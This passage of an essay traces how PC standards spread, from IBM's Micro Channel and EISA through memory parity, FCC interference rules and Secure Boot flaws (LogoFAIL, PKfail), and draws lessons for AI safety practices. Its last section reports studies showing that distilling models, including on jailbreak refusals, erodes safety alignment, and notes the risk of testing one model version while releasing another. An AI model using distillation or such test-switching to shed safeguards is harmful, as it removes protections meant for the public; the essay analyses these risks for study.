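IBM held patents on the Micro Channel, so even a copy developed in a cleanroom would have infringed them without a licence. Lewis reported that Dell and Tandy were willing to pay between 1 and 5 percent of sales for the rights, and that lawyers were still negotiating the exact rates. Mitac, a Taiwanese clone maker, agreed to pay 1 percent of its relevant past sales once, and then royalties in the same range. Tech Monitor reported that the royalties on its current products were 3 percent in the United States and 2 percent elsewhere. *IBM's New Flavor* adds that the patents also covered expansion cards, so card makers needed licences too.

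These royalties are a common explanation for the clone makers' resistance, and surely a partly correct one. Dataquest says that Compaq and its allies did not want to pay them. Clone makers competed on price, so a few percent of sales could be a large part of their profit. A company that sold 50,000 machines a year at $2,000 and kept $200 on each would earn $10 million. A 3 percent royalty would take $60 of that $200, so the company would have to sell about 71,000 machines to earn the same.

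But the royalties cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM wanted them on the old design as well. Slater reported in *IBM's PC and AT patents* (1988) that IBM had surprised the industry that year by expecting payment for PC and AT compatibles. One of its patents, from 1974, covered virtually any computer with a DMA controller, a common chip that moves data without occupying the processor. Mitac's agreement covered IBM's older designs along with the PS/2. If a clone maker had to pay IBM in either case, the royalty was a weaker reason to avoid the Micro Channel.

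Some manufacturers also told the press that licensing was no obstacle. Tandy, Dell and Olivetti all announced Micro Channel computers in April 1988, and Patton and Stone (1988) reported Tandy's plans in *Tandy to Ship MCA-Based PC in July*. Companies about to sell a product have a reason to play down licensing problems. Five months later, Tandy and Olivetti helped to launch a rival bus, so they seem not to have relied on Micro Channel alone.

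### The reply from nine competitors

On September 13, 1988, nine manufacturers announced the Extended Industry Standard Architecture (EISA). They were Compaq, AST Research, Hewlett-Packard, Tandy, Wyse, Zenith Data Systems, NEC, Epson and Olivetti. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alliance of 60 Firms Announces Plans to Develop New System* (1988), more than 50 other companies endorsed the plan, including Intel and Microsoft.

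EISA was also a 32-bit bus, but it accepted the old cards. Its slots had two layers of contacts. An old card reached only the upper layer and worked as before, while a new card had longer pins that also reached the lower one. A year later, InfoWorld (1989) gave EISA's transfer rate as 33 megabytes per second, against 40 for the Micro Channel. A manager at AST called the rates "virtually equal". AST was one of the nine companies behind EISA, so he or she was not a neutral judge, but made the fair point that most computers lacked enough high-speed memory to take full advantage of either rate.

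This is some evidence that IBM could have kept the old cards working with a modest loss of speed. *IBM's New Flavor* concludes that IBM broke compatibility to shut out the clones. IBM denied this and said it had designed the bus to be technically superior and to meet future demands. IBM may have had both motives.

When the companies announced EISA in September 1988, they did not expect to sell any EISA computers until late 1989. The announcement may have helped them anyway. Analysts told the *Los Angeles Times* that many businesses might put off new purchases until the EISA machines came out. Farrell and Saloner had argued that announcing a product early can decide this kind of contest, because it changes what buyers expect.

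Many observers at first expected IBM to prevail. Haigh quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who said in 1987 that clone makers would have to match the new design to keep their corporate customers. Zachmann (1990), a columnist for *PC Magazine*, recalled that many people had assumed the Micro Channel would become the standard because each of IBM's earlier buses had. As late as June 1989, Dataquest thought IBM held "the winning hand". It estimated that 1.8 million Micro Channel machines existed at the end of 1988 and predicted 4.9 million by the end of 1990.

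Those numbers were large, but Dataquest also counted nearly 33 million MS-DOS PCs shipped since 1983, about 18 for every Micro Channel machine. Seventeen months after the PS/2's launch, 66 percent of the business computers sold each month still had the old bus and only 20 percent had the Micro Channel, according to *IBM's New Flavor*. By January 1990, Zachmann considered the Micro Channel IBM's standard "and nobody else's".

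EISA did not replace the old bus either. Dataquest had predicted that EISA would shrink to a niche, and this part of the forecast was about right. Most people kept buying AT-bus machines until they needed a faster bus, and by then the industry was moving to PCI. The nine companies had stopped IBM from changing the standard, but they did not establish a new one themselves.

### Why the clone makers did not follow

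IBM had successfully changed the standard only three years before the PS/2. When it widened the bus for the PC AT in 1984, the clone makers quickly copied it. IBM was not yet asking them for royalties, their customers' existing cards still worked, and a manufacturer that ignored the AT would have been selling a slower computer. In 1987 IBM was still the largest manufacturer, but the clone makers had much less to gain from copying the PS/2.

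Clone makers would have been worse off if they had followed IBM to the Micro Channel. They would have paid to redesign their computers and lost the use of the old cards, and most of their customers would not have noticed any improvement. IBM also intended to stay ahead of them. One of its engineers told Lewis that by the time the clone makers had something resembling the Micro Channel, "we'll have made improvements in it". A company that refused to follow could go on selling AT-bus machines to the majority of buyers, and each refusal made the old bus a safer choice for the next company.

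Even a follower could raise the standard under better conditions, as Compaq did with the Deskpro 386. Compaq released it in September 1986, before IBM had a computer with the 80386 processor. *Newsweek* called it a calculated risk because customers might wait for IBM. But Compaq had fitted the 80386 into the existing AT design, so old programs and cards still worked. Other manufacturers could buy the processor from Intel, and specialist makers of motherboards, the main circuit boards, soon copied Compaq's engineering.

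The PS/2's failure shows only that leadership can fail when other companies gain nothing by following. IBM could not raise the standard under those conditions, despite its size, its reputation and the early expectations in its favour. A safety pledge can have the same weakness if it burdens one AI developer and gives its rivals no reason to make the same pledge, and some developers have since retreated from promises to pause.

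IBM more or less conceded the point on the day of the EISA announcement, when it introduced a new PS/2 that accepted the old AT cards. The *Los Angeles Times* cited Dataquest figures showing that IBM's share of the personal computer market had fallen from 41 percent in 1985 to 30 percent in 1987. The PS/2 cannot have caused all of this fall, because it was on sale for only part of 1987. The clones were already taking IBM's customers, which is probably why IBM wanted a bus it could control.

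### Intel and Microsoft

Bill Machrone of *PC Magazine* had seen the change coming. He wrote in November 1985 that the market IBM had created did not necessarily need IBM to make the machines, and that IBM "had better conform" to the standards like everyone else. In 1986 the magazine changed "IBM personal computers" in its subtitle to "IBM-standard personal computing".

For several years after 1987, no single company controlled the PC's design. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls this period the most interesting and least studied part of the PC's history, because the machines improved faster than ever. By 1996 a high-end PC had about 100 times the processing power of the original AT. Most of the improvement came from companies that made a better processor, disk or card without changing how it connected to the rest of the computer. IBM had lost first place in the PC market by 1994.

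Intel and Microsoft gained influence because nearly every manufacturer depended on them. Microsoft could sell an operating system for any PC, regardless of which company assembled it or which bus it used. Dataquest predicted in 1989 that Microsoft would certainly benefit whichever bus won. Intel was in a similar position with processors, although competitors made compatible chips.

Intel used patents against those competitors, and more cleverly than IBM had. IBM had asked manufacturers to pay for following its design. According to *Microprocessor Report*, Intel began in 1992 to ask computer makers for royalties only if they used another company's version of its processors. The fee was $15 for each 386-based computer.

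Computers using ATX, Intel's new layout for the motherboard and case, appeared in 1996. ATX changed the power connections and made room for more sockets at the back of the case. Haigh considers Intel the first company since IBM able to introduce a new standard format. ATX did not fit the old cases and power supplies, but it let manufacturers put sound, graphics and network connections directly on the motherboard and use fewer separate cards.

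Intel probably also benefited from making its money from parts. When IBM proposed a new bus, Compaq had to consider whether adopting it would help its largest rival sell computers. A new format from Intel did not raise the same worry, since Compaq and its competitors could all buy the parts. People started to call the machines "Wintel" computers, after Microsoft Windows and Intel, and IBM's name dropped out of the description.

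### How much was due to network effects?

Langlois and Robertson tell much of the same history but give network effects a smaller role. They argue that moving software between different computers was cheaper than people had expected.

Their example is Microsoft, whose programmers by the summer of 1980 wrote code in a neutral form on a Digital minicomputer, then used a translator program to convert it for each type of personal computer. Smaller publishers without such a system would usually write for the most popular machine first. But firms could also make money by adapting programs for unusual machines, and small firms could easily enter the software business. In the model, when translation is cheap, an incompatible computer would soon have more than 100 programs.

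Langlois and Robertson put more weight on modular design. In the early 1980s nobody knew all the uses people would find for a small computer. A $3,500 machine could do the work of a $10,000 word processor, keep a company's accounts, or play games. Buyers with different needs could start with the same basic computer and add different cards and programs. Many companies could also work on different parts at the same time, so the industry learned quickly from trial and error. When one part, such as the memory or the display, held the computer back, specialist companies competed to improve it.

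In the model, modular design raises a, the quality of the machine, and keeps raising it after the sale as better parts appear. This would explain why the two most successful machines of the period, the Apple II and the IBM PC, were also the most modular. It also explains Digital's failure well. Digital had good engineers, but they were competing with hundreds of outside companies improving parts for the PC.

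The TI Professional is harder for Langlois and Robertson to explain. It ran MS-DOS, and easy translation should have supplied it with software, yet they themselves attribute its failure to incomplete compatibility with IBM. Translation was also least helpful for programs that bypassed the BIOS, such as Lotus 1-2-3 and Flight Simulator, because programmers had to rewrite the parts that depended on IBM's hardware. Network effects therefore seem to be the better explanation of why clones had to match the PC so exactly, and modular design the better explanation of why it was worth matching.

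Both explanations fit the Micro Channel, so it does not settle the matter. Someone who emphasises network effects can point to the millions of existing machines and cards that were incompatible with it. Langlois and Robertson argue that in a decentralised network of producers, a company that tries to dictate standards risks isolation if the others do not follow. They add that users and manufacturers may ignore even a technically superior part when the cost of changing exceeds the benefit.

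Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object to network-effect theory more broadly. They argue that economists have modelled network externalities badly and applied the idea where it does not belong, and that ownership and contracts can often solve the problem. They mainly dispute the claim that network effects make markets fail, which is different from the claim that buyers care about compatibility. They would be right to object if someone claimed that network effects trapped the PC industry with an inferior bus, because the industry kept the AT bus while it was good enough for most people and moved to PCI when faster cards became useful.

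The disagreement also affects what to expect from AI safety practices. If the PC standard spread mainly because of network effects, a safety practice will spread only if each developer benefits when others use it. If Langlois and Robertson are right, a testing tool could spread without that benefit, as long as developers can connect it to their existing systems and outsiders can improve it.

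## Which features spread among clones and which did not

If programs and add-on cards forced clones to match the IBM PC, clone makers should have copied the features that programs and cards used, and changed or dropped the others when that saved money. The table lists ten features to test this prediction. The last three protect the user or the neighbours. They are the closest thing in the PC's history to an AI safety practice, because programs and cards work just as well without them.

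| Feature | Did software or cards depend on it? | Did a law or a powerful firm require it? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS calls | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expansion slots | Yes | No | Yes |
| Display memory at IBM's addresses | Yes | No | Yes |
| IBM's floppy disk format | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra colours on composite monitors | A few games | No | Rarely |
| BASIC language in a chip | A handful of IBM programs | No | No |
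| Cassette port | Almost none | No | No |
| Memory parity checking | No | No | At first, but most makers dropped it from 1994 |
| Limits on radio interference | No | Yes, a US regulator from 1981 | Yes, with a good deal of evasion |
| Secure Boot | Not at first | Yes, Microsoft from 2012 | Yes, with serious faults |

The first seven rows fit the claim well. Most of their detail comes from *What defines an IBM PC compatible?*, an unsigned post on a forum for collectors of old software. Its author clearly knows the machines, but the post is one person's account.

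### What clone makers copied and what they left out

A hard disk card could work in a clone that copied IBM's interface, even if the card's electronics were nothing like IBM's. The card's maker put its own disk routine in a chip on the card. When the PC started, the BIOS searched part of the memory in steps of 2,048 bytes for a chip whose contents began with the bytes 55h and AAh, and ran the program it found there. That program wrote the address of the card's disk routine into entry 13h of the interrupt table. MS-DOS then reached the hard disk through the same INT 13h call that it used for floppy disks. The card needed no extra driver software, but it needed a BIOS that carried out the search and a slot that followed IBM's specification.

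According to *What defines an IBM PC compatible?*, Eagle's first attempt at a clone, the Eagle 1600, had IBM-style slots but could not exchange data with cards 16 bits at a time. Its serial port used an incompatible chip, and its floppy drive could not reliably write disks for an IBM PC. It still ran some IBM software. Eagle's next machine, the Eagle PC, fixed nearly all of these problems.

Clone makers also copied features that nobody would have chosen. IBM had placed the display memory above the first 640 kilobytes, which limited programs to that much ordinary memory. Clone makers could not move the display memory without breaking Lotus 1-2-3. Some programs relied on the 4.77-megahertz speed of IBM's processor for their timing, so makers of faster "turbo" clones added a switch that slowed the machine down.

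Features that programs didn't use disappeared quickly. The IBM PC had a port for storing programs on a cassette recorder, possibly so that IBM could advertise a low starting price for a machine with no disk drive. Almost nobody used the port, and clone makers left it out. IBM also built a version of the BASIC programming language into the PC's chips. Only a handful of IBM's own programs needed it there, and clone makers could license a disk version from Microsoft that ran most other BASIC programs.

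IBM's colour card normally showed four colours in graphics mode, but on a composite monitor, which worked like a television, neighbouring dots blurred together and programmers could use this to get 16. Most clone makers ignored this trick, even though Flight Simulator used it. Without it, the program presumably still ran but looked worse, which buyers forgave more easily than a blank screen.

### Memory parity

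Memory chips occasionally corrupt a stored bit. IBM's PC could detect most of these errors because it stored nine bits for every eight bits of data. The ninth, the parity bit, made the total number of 1s odd. For example, the letter A is 01000001, which has two 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If a fault turns the A into a C, 01000011, the total including the parity bit becomes four. The memory circuits detect the even total and stop the computer with an error message. Parity cannot correct the error, and it misses an error that changes two bits at once.

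*Parity Checking* (2008), an unsigned blog post, gives the fullest account of what happened to parity. It dates the change to 1994 and 1995, when several large manufacturers began selling PCs without parity to reduce their prices. They did not advertise the omission, and most of their competitors soon followed. At first, customers who knew to ask could still get parity by paying 10 to 15 percent more for the memory. That figure is plausible, since parity adds a ninth bit to every eight, or 12.5 percent more memory.

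*Parity Checking* also claims that all PCs originally had parity, which seems to be slightly wrong. On a forum for old computers, kool kitty89 recalls that IBM's boards required it, but that some early clone boards let users switch it off and a few had no room for the ninth bit. This is a collector's memory, but it fits the general pattern, because no program needed parity to run.

The choice became much narrower in 1995. A chipset is the group of chips that connects the processor to the memory and the rest of the computer, and it determines whether a PC can use parity. Intel began producing the 430FX chipset, or Triton, for its Pentium processor in February 1995. According to *Parity Checking*, Triton was the first major chipset without parity support, and nearly every Pentium motherboard sold that year had it. Manufacturers who used Triton could not offer parity even to customers willing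 to pay for it.

*Vendors Fight for Pentium Core-Logic Market* (Yao, *Microprocessor Report*, August 1995) lists the minimum features that a Pentium chipset needed to compete, and compares eight chipsets on about twenty points, from cache size to the number of expansion slots. Neither list includes parity. Chipset buyers evidently cared about speed and price, and error checking had become a feature for special customers. Intel was preparing a second version of its Triton chipset, Triton II, with error correction, which repairs single-bit errors as well as detecting them. Yao describes Triton II as an extension of Triton to "fault-tolerant computing".

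The timing makes sense because memory was becoming a larger part of a PC's cost. Yao expected Windows 95 to raise the average PC's memory from 6 megabytes to 12 in 1996, during a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Memory cost roughly $30 a megabyte at the time, so parity would have added about $45 to a PC with 12 megabytes. A clone maker that made a $200 profit on each $2,000 machine would have given up more than a fifth of that profit for a feature most customers would never notice was missing.

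Some customers did notice the missing parity logic. In December 1995, users of the NetBSD operating system discussed a Triton motherboard on a mailing list, and one argued that a crash was better than a bad financial transaction. Hubbard (1995) agreed and added, "I never regarded the Triton's lack of parity logic a 'feature.'" Another user in the thread (1995) replied that the average person had probably seen less than one parity error, and that his own computer ran for months with parity turned off.

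The second user had a point. Early memory chips made more errors because their packaging contained traces of uranium and thorium, whose radiation could change a stored bit. *Memory Parity and ECC* (2008), from the same blog as *Parity Checking*, reports that manufacturers had almost eliminated this source of errors, and that many people saw this as justification for dropping parity. Parity might well have been poor value for someone who mostly played games.

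Months without a crash are weak evidence that a PC's memory was working correctly. Without parity, a wrong bit might change a digit in a spreadsheet, and the user would have no way of knowing. A PC with parity would stop when it detected the error, so the safer machine could look less reliable. It is hard to say how much damage dropping parity did, because PCs without it kept no record of their memory errors.

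Some Intel chipsets still supported parity, including Triton II and the 440FX, the 1996 chipset for the more expensive Pentium Pro. Companies that ran servers were willing to pay for it. However, *Parity Checking* counts Triton II as the only later Intel chipset for the Pentium that supported it.

### Limits on radio interference

A computer's circuits give off radio waves as they switch on and off millions of times a second. In the 1970s an Altair owner wrote a program that used these waves to play a Beatles song through a nearby radio. The waves could also interfere with a neighbour's television picture.

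The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated radio and television, had just dealt with a similar problem with citizens' band (CB) radios. *Waves Of Interference* (Smith, 2025) cites a 1977 news report that CB radios caused 83 percent of the television interference complaints the FCC received. In 1978 the FCC was still considering a voluntary approach to interference, and noted that customers might prefer cheaper equipment without the extra protection. But in September 1979 it set limits on interference from computers. Its main concern was "protecting an individual who is receiving interference from his neighbor's computer".

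The market was unlikely to solve the problem of radio interference because a well-shielded PC mainly protected the buyer's neighbours, whereas parity memory at least protected the buyer's own data.

Manufacturers had until January 1981 to comply with the FCC's limits. These were looser for Class A equipment, marketed for business and industrial use, than for Class B equipment, marketed for homes. *Why was the Model I discontinued?*, a page about one of Radio Shack's early computers, says that a computer sold for both uses had to meet the stricter limits, and that companies could no longer sell computers that did not comply. The IBM PC came out seven months after the deadline, so IBM and the clone makers had to follow the rules from the beginning.

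Before selling a new PC, a manufacturer had to measure the machine's emissions and send the results to the FCC with a detailed description of the machine. ARRL, the American association of amateur radio operators, reported that approval could take 35 days or more. Manufacturers mostly complied by adding metal shielding. Leemon (1986), in the *COMPUTE!* magazine column *Microscope*, thought the limits were not hard to meet if the company designed the product correctly and did not cut too many corners.

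The FCC could be strict. In 1986 Tandy announced two new PC compatibles, the 1000 EX and 1000 SX, before the FCC had approved them. The machines failed to win approval, and the FCC would not let Tandy's dealers turn them on, even for display. Tandy brought them into compliance and announced on September 16 that the FCC had certified both. Leemon also reports that the FCC had moved that year to stop the import and sale of unapproved IBM compatibles. Foreign clone makers then all applied at once, which caused delays. Apparently quite a few of them had been selling in the United States without approval.

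Certification did not guarantee that the computers in shops met the limits. In August 1988, the *Los Angeles Times* item *Some 75% of personal computers recently tested* relayed a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that three quarters of the PCs the FCC had recently tested had failed. Some companies had allegedly modified one computer to pass the test and sold the rest without the modification. The item does not say how the FCC chose the machines. If the FCC mostly tested PCs it suspected of exceeding the limits, the failure rate for all PCs was lower than 75 percent.

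This kind of cheating would not have worked with Lotus 1-2-3. Customers ran Lotus on the computer they had bought, so every machine had to pass. But customers had no equipment to measure radio emissions, and the FCC could test only a few machines. A safety test for an AI model has the same weakness as the FCC's test if the developer tests one version and releases another.

The rules were also a poor fit for an industry that built computers from interchangeable parts. In its 1995 proposal, the FCC explained that manufacturers had to test and get approval for every combination of main board, power supply and case (Federal Register, 1995). A small company that offered five boards, four power supplies and six cases would have needed 120 approvals. The FCC called this extremely burdensome for small manufacturers. Many small assemblers probably ignored the rule, although the proposal does not give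 a number.

In 1996 the FCC replaced its own approval with a declaration by the manufacturer. *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedures for Digital Devices* (1996) required an accredited laboratory to do the testing and the manufacturer to keep the records. The FCC could ask for the test data within 14 days and a sample machine within 60, and could fine a company that did not provide them. A company could assemble a PC from parts that already had declarations without testing it again. The small company in the example could then use 15 declarations, one for each part, instead of 120 approvals.

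The FCC estimated that the change would save the industry $250 million a year and protect radio users just as well. ARRL was less confident and asked the agency to strengthen enforcement against companies that broke the rules. Neither published failure rates that would allow a comparison before and after 1996, so it is unclear who was right. The FCC continued to issue some fines. CommLawBlog (2007), a blog by communications lawyers, describes a $63,000 fine against a company for selling rack-mounted computer equipment it had not properly tested and documented, but calls the fine unusual because the agency rarely pursued Class A equipment.

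The FCC's rules were far more effective at keeping radio shielding in PCs than the market was at keeping parity checking. Both features added to the cost of a PC, and customers could rarely see either. Dropping parity might bring a few complaints, but a manufacturer that dropped shielding could lose the right to sell its computers in the United States.

### Secure Boot

By 2012 most new PCs had firmware (software built into a device) based on the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), a newer standard that replaced the BIOS. Malicious software that takes control while the firmware is starting the computer runs before Windows or any antivirus program can look for it.

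Secure Boot checks this start-up software. The firmware runs a program only if the program has an acceptable digital signature. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and the firmware checks it with the matching public key. Another key, the Platform Key, controls who can change the list of accepted signers. The computer's manufacturer is supposed to create the Platform Key and keep its private half in secure hardware, according to *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a note from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws.

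Microsoft made Secure Boot a condition of certification for Windows 8, which it released in October 2012. A manufacturer could legally sell a PC without Secure Boot, but the PC could not carry the Windows 8 logo. Almost every large PC maker sold Windows machines and wanted the logo, so Secure Boot soon became standard.

It is hard to know how many manufacturers would have adopted Secure Boot without Microsoft. Firmware suppliers were already preparing for it, since some of the test keys that security researchers later found date from 2011. But few customers were asking for a check on their start-up software, and the timing of adoption fits Microsoft's requirement.

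IBM had failed to impose the Micro Channel on the same industry, but Microsoft was in a better position to impose Secure Boot. Unlike the Micro Channel, Secure Boot required no new cards. Firmware suppliers did most of the work, and owners of ordinary PCs could switch Secure Boot off to run an older operating system. Manufacturers had been able to keep using the AT bus instead of the Micro Channel, but they had no easy replacement for Windows.

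### Shared firmware and shared faults

Like the clone makers of the 1980s, PC manufacturers buy most of their firmware from a few suppliers, mainly American Megatrends (AMI), Insyde and Phoenix. This let them adopt Secure Boot quickly, but two sets of flaws showed the disadvantage of depending on so few suppliers.

The security company Binarly announced the first, LogoFAIL, in 2023. UEFI firmware can show the manufacturer's logo while the computer starts, so it contains code that reads image files. Binarly's *The Far-Reaching Consequences of LogoFAIL* (2023) reported mistakes in this code that could let an attacker get around Secure Boot. The researchers first found them in Lenovo computers and then realised that all three suppliers had similar problems. CERT/CC explains that suppliers and manufacturers reuse the image-reading code in many forms, sometimes after modifying it, so a mistake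 can spread well beyond the product where it started.

Binarly estimated that hundreds of models from Intel, Acer, Lenovo and other companies were potentially vulnerable. SC Media cites an estimate of the suppliers' reach from Binarly's chief executive, that 95 percent of devices use firmware from one of the three suppliers. SC Media notes that attackers could not exploit the flaws on every affected device. Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has a reason to emphasise how common they are.

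Binarly points out that two researchers had already demonstrated an attack at a security conference in 2009 on an image reader in the UEFI reference code, which suppliers use as a starting point. By 2023 the firmware could read five image formats, so it had more code that could contain mistakes.

The second flaw, PKfail, had a simpler cause. AMI gave its customers sample Platform Keys for testing, with names such as "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace them before selling the computers, but some did not. The private half of one sample key later leaked. A computer with that key still had Secure Boot, possibly switched on, but the owner could no longer rely on it.

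Nobody seems to have checked reliably for test keys in finished products. CERT/CC found no automatic safeguard to keep them out, and Microsoft's certification evidently did not catch them all. According to SecurityWeek, the first affected firmware dates from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024, so manufacturers made the same mistake for almost as long as they had been shipping Secure Boot.

Counts of the affected models differ. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) cites 813 products, while Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices and 791 firmware* reports a rise from 513 models to 972. The counts may cover different things or dates. A safer estimate is several hundred models, including some from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Fujitsu and Supermicro.

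Estimates of the share of firmware with the flaw are a little more consistent. Candid.Technology reports that over 10 percent of the firmware in Binarly's own collection had an untrusted key. Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking, and Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, found such keys in 791 of 10,095 uploads, or 7.8 percent. (Pagani gives 8.5 percent, which is 791 divided by the 9,304 safe files instead of by all uploads.) The first figure covers only Binarly's collection and the second only what people chose to upload, so neither comes from a random sample of the world's PCs.

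About nine in ten of the bad keys in the uploads came from AMI. Pagani also found 61 files with an Insyde key from 2011, some of them for devices still on sale, and four with an example key from Phoenix. Phoenix told CERT/CC that this particular key did not affect it, but admitted that all firmware suppliers had had the problem "at one time or another".

The two flaws call for different remedies. A supplier could fix LogoFAIL in its code once for all its customers, although each manufacturer still had to pass the fix on. With PKfail, the supplier had labelled the keys clearly, and the mistake was the manufacturers' failure to replace them. CERT/CC's PKfail page, last revised in January 2025, still listed nine of the 15 companies it had contacted as "unknown", including Dell, HP and Lenovo. Similar lapses have continued with other keys. Binarly (2025) reported that 15 firmware files for Gigabyte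 devices contained leaked keys from the laptop maker Clevo.

Shared firmware made Secure Boot much easier to adopt. If every manufacturer had written its own, there would probably have been more mistakes in total, but each would have affected fewer computers. AI developers who share testing software face a similar trade-off, since an error in the scoring would affect every developer's results.

### Exceptions

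Parity does not fit the pattern perfectly. No software depended on it and no law required it, yet most clones had it for more than a decade. Clone makers probably kept it because they were copying the rest of IBM's memory design and suppliers sold memory with the ninth bit included. A harmless default can evidently last a long time without enforcement. Parity became vulnerable when memory costs rose and a few large companies found they could drop it without losing customers.

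Features that made a PC faster are a bigger exception. Yao observed that once an important feature appeared in one company's chipset, the others soon had it too. Neither programs nor regulators required faster memory or a faster disk connection, but customers and magazine reviewers could measure the difference. A protective feature could spread the same way if buyers could see that it worked. To see that parity checking worked, buyers would have needed some measure of the errors it caught, and manufacturers had little reason to publish one.

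Cause and effect are also hard to separate here, because programmers relied on features they expected every PC to have. Software may have used a feature because it was already common, as well as helping to make it common. The cassette port is slight evidence that being common was not enough to attract software, since every original IBM PC had one and programmers ignored it.

Features that software stopped depending on provide better evidence. Newer operating systems used their own drivers instead of BIOS calls after startup, and the old calls gradually became unnecessary. Manufacturers kept them for years so customers could run older systems. Intel then phased out support for the old BIOS between 2020 and 2024, and many new PCs can no longer start MS-DOS, which the first clones had to run.

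## What AI developers copy from each other, and how it differs from a BIOS

A company that copied the PC's BIOS in 1983 could buy a full description of it, test its copy against a PC bought in a shop, and sell more computers if the copy worked. AI developers copy at least four things from each other, of which only the first is much like a BIOS: the interface that programs use to reach a model, the model's abilities, its safe behaviour, and the company's safety procedures.

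| What developers copy | Does a full specification exist? | Can an outsider test the copy? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC BIOS | Yes, IBM printed the code | Yes, by running existing programs | The clone maker and its customers, at IBM's expense |
| Programming interface | Yes, in public documentation | Yes, by running existing programs | The copier, its customers and often the original developer |
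| Abilities | No, unless the developer releases the model itself | Mostly, with benchmarks | The copier, usually at the original developer's expense |
| Safe behaviour | No, only descriptions of what the developer wants | Partly, but the tests disagree | Mostly the public |
| Safety procedures | Only in outline | Rarely, without access to the company | The public, and rivals that already follow them |

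### Interfaces

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program can send to another. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced an API called Chat Completions. A program sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labelled with who wrote it. The API returns the reply in a fixed format, along with the reason the model stopped writing.

Many programmers wrote applications for this API, so other companies began to accept the same requests. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its API to accept them, and Google added a compatible version for its Gemini models in November 2024. A programmer can often move an application to another company's model by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name. Some copies are incomplete. The compatible version Anthropic offered in 2025 silently ignored most of the settings it did not support, so an application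 might run but behave a little differently.

OpenAI introduced the Responses API in March 2025 as the successor to Chat Completions, but kept the older interface running. More than a year later, the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) reported that Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model would be compatible with Chat Completions. Existing applications seem to have kept the older interface in use, much as existing expansion cards kept the AT bus in use.

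The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to outside software such as calendars and databases. The application first requests a list of the software's functions and the inputs each one needs. The model chooses a function, the application sends the request in the format MCP specifies, and the software returns a result or an error. Five AI applications and 200 tools might need 1,000 separate connectors without a common protocol, but they need only 205 with MCP, one for each application and tool.

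OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google did so the following month. The protocol came from Anthropic, a direct rival, but supporting it let their products use every tool written for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also benefited, because a larger market attracted more toolmakers. The same network effect led clone makers to match the IBM PC, and with MCP it took hold within months.

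Neither interface makes a model safer. Chat Completions specifies where the answer appears in the reply, but the answer could be a refusal or instructions for a crime. Common interfaces may weaken safeguards a little, since a customer who dislikes one model's refusals can switch to another in minutes. But they also help testers, because a single tool such as Inspect can put the same questions to many companies' models.

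### Abilities

The easiest way to copy a model's abilities is to download its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Some developers publish them, and anyone with enough computing power can then run an exact copy. A developer can also follow a rival's published research, which provides the method but not the data. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason, and other groups soon reproduced parts of the work.

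If the weights are secret, a company can still use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A distiller collects a model's answers without seeing its weights, much as Compaq worked out the BIOS's responses without reading IBM's code. The BIOS had a short list of calls, but people can ask a language model anything, so the distiller has to choose a sample of questions.

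In the simplest version, the distiller chooses prompts x₁ to x_N, records the teacher's answers y₁ to y_N, and adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to prompt i. L is small when the student would probably have given the same answers. Prompts that the distiller did not choose do not appear in the sum. If every prompt is about programming, nothing in the training rewards the student for refusing to help someone grow a pathogen. The changes to its weights may also disturb refusals that it had already learned.

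In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by exchanging over 16 million messages and replies with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in a joint security advisory. They concluded that distillation had significantly reduced the time and money the accused companies needed to train a frontier model. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the agencies call the practice a threat to American technological leadership, so neither is a neutral source on how much the copying helped.

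Copyright probably helps AI developers less than it helped IBM. American copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers may not qualify, and Anthropic's complaint is based on its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. Some buyers seem to worry about the legal risk anyway. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*, Microsoft advertised that it had trained its new model without distillation. Phoenix had offered a similar assurance about its cleanroom BIOS and backed it with insurance.

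### Do the safeguards survive copying?

Anthropic warned in the same announcement that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The warning serves Anthropic's interests, but most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 support it, at least for small models.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a student model based on Meta's Llama 3 8B and trained on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model that the researchers considered safety-trained. They tested both models and the unmodified Llama on 50 harmful medical prompts. An automated classifier judged the student's answers unsafe for 43 prompts, Meditron's for 33 and the unmodified Llama's for 23. However, Meditron was a poor example to learn from, since about two thirds of its own answers were unsafe.

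Training on the answers of a much safer teacher model can still make student models less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students safer by training them on OpenAI's o1-mini's answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Although o1-mini gave in to only 3.1 percent of jailbreaks, the students became less safe. The paper offers two plausible hypotheses, that the students magnified the teacher's few mistakes and that they learned the wording of its refusals without the reasoning that produced them.

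Harmless training material can also weaken refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that student models from several families became more useful after distillation on ordinary tasks, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question during training, made the effect stronger. The researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the effect might differ in size if they trained the whole model.

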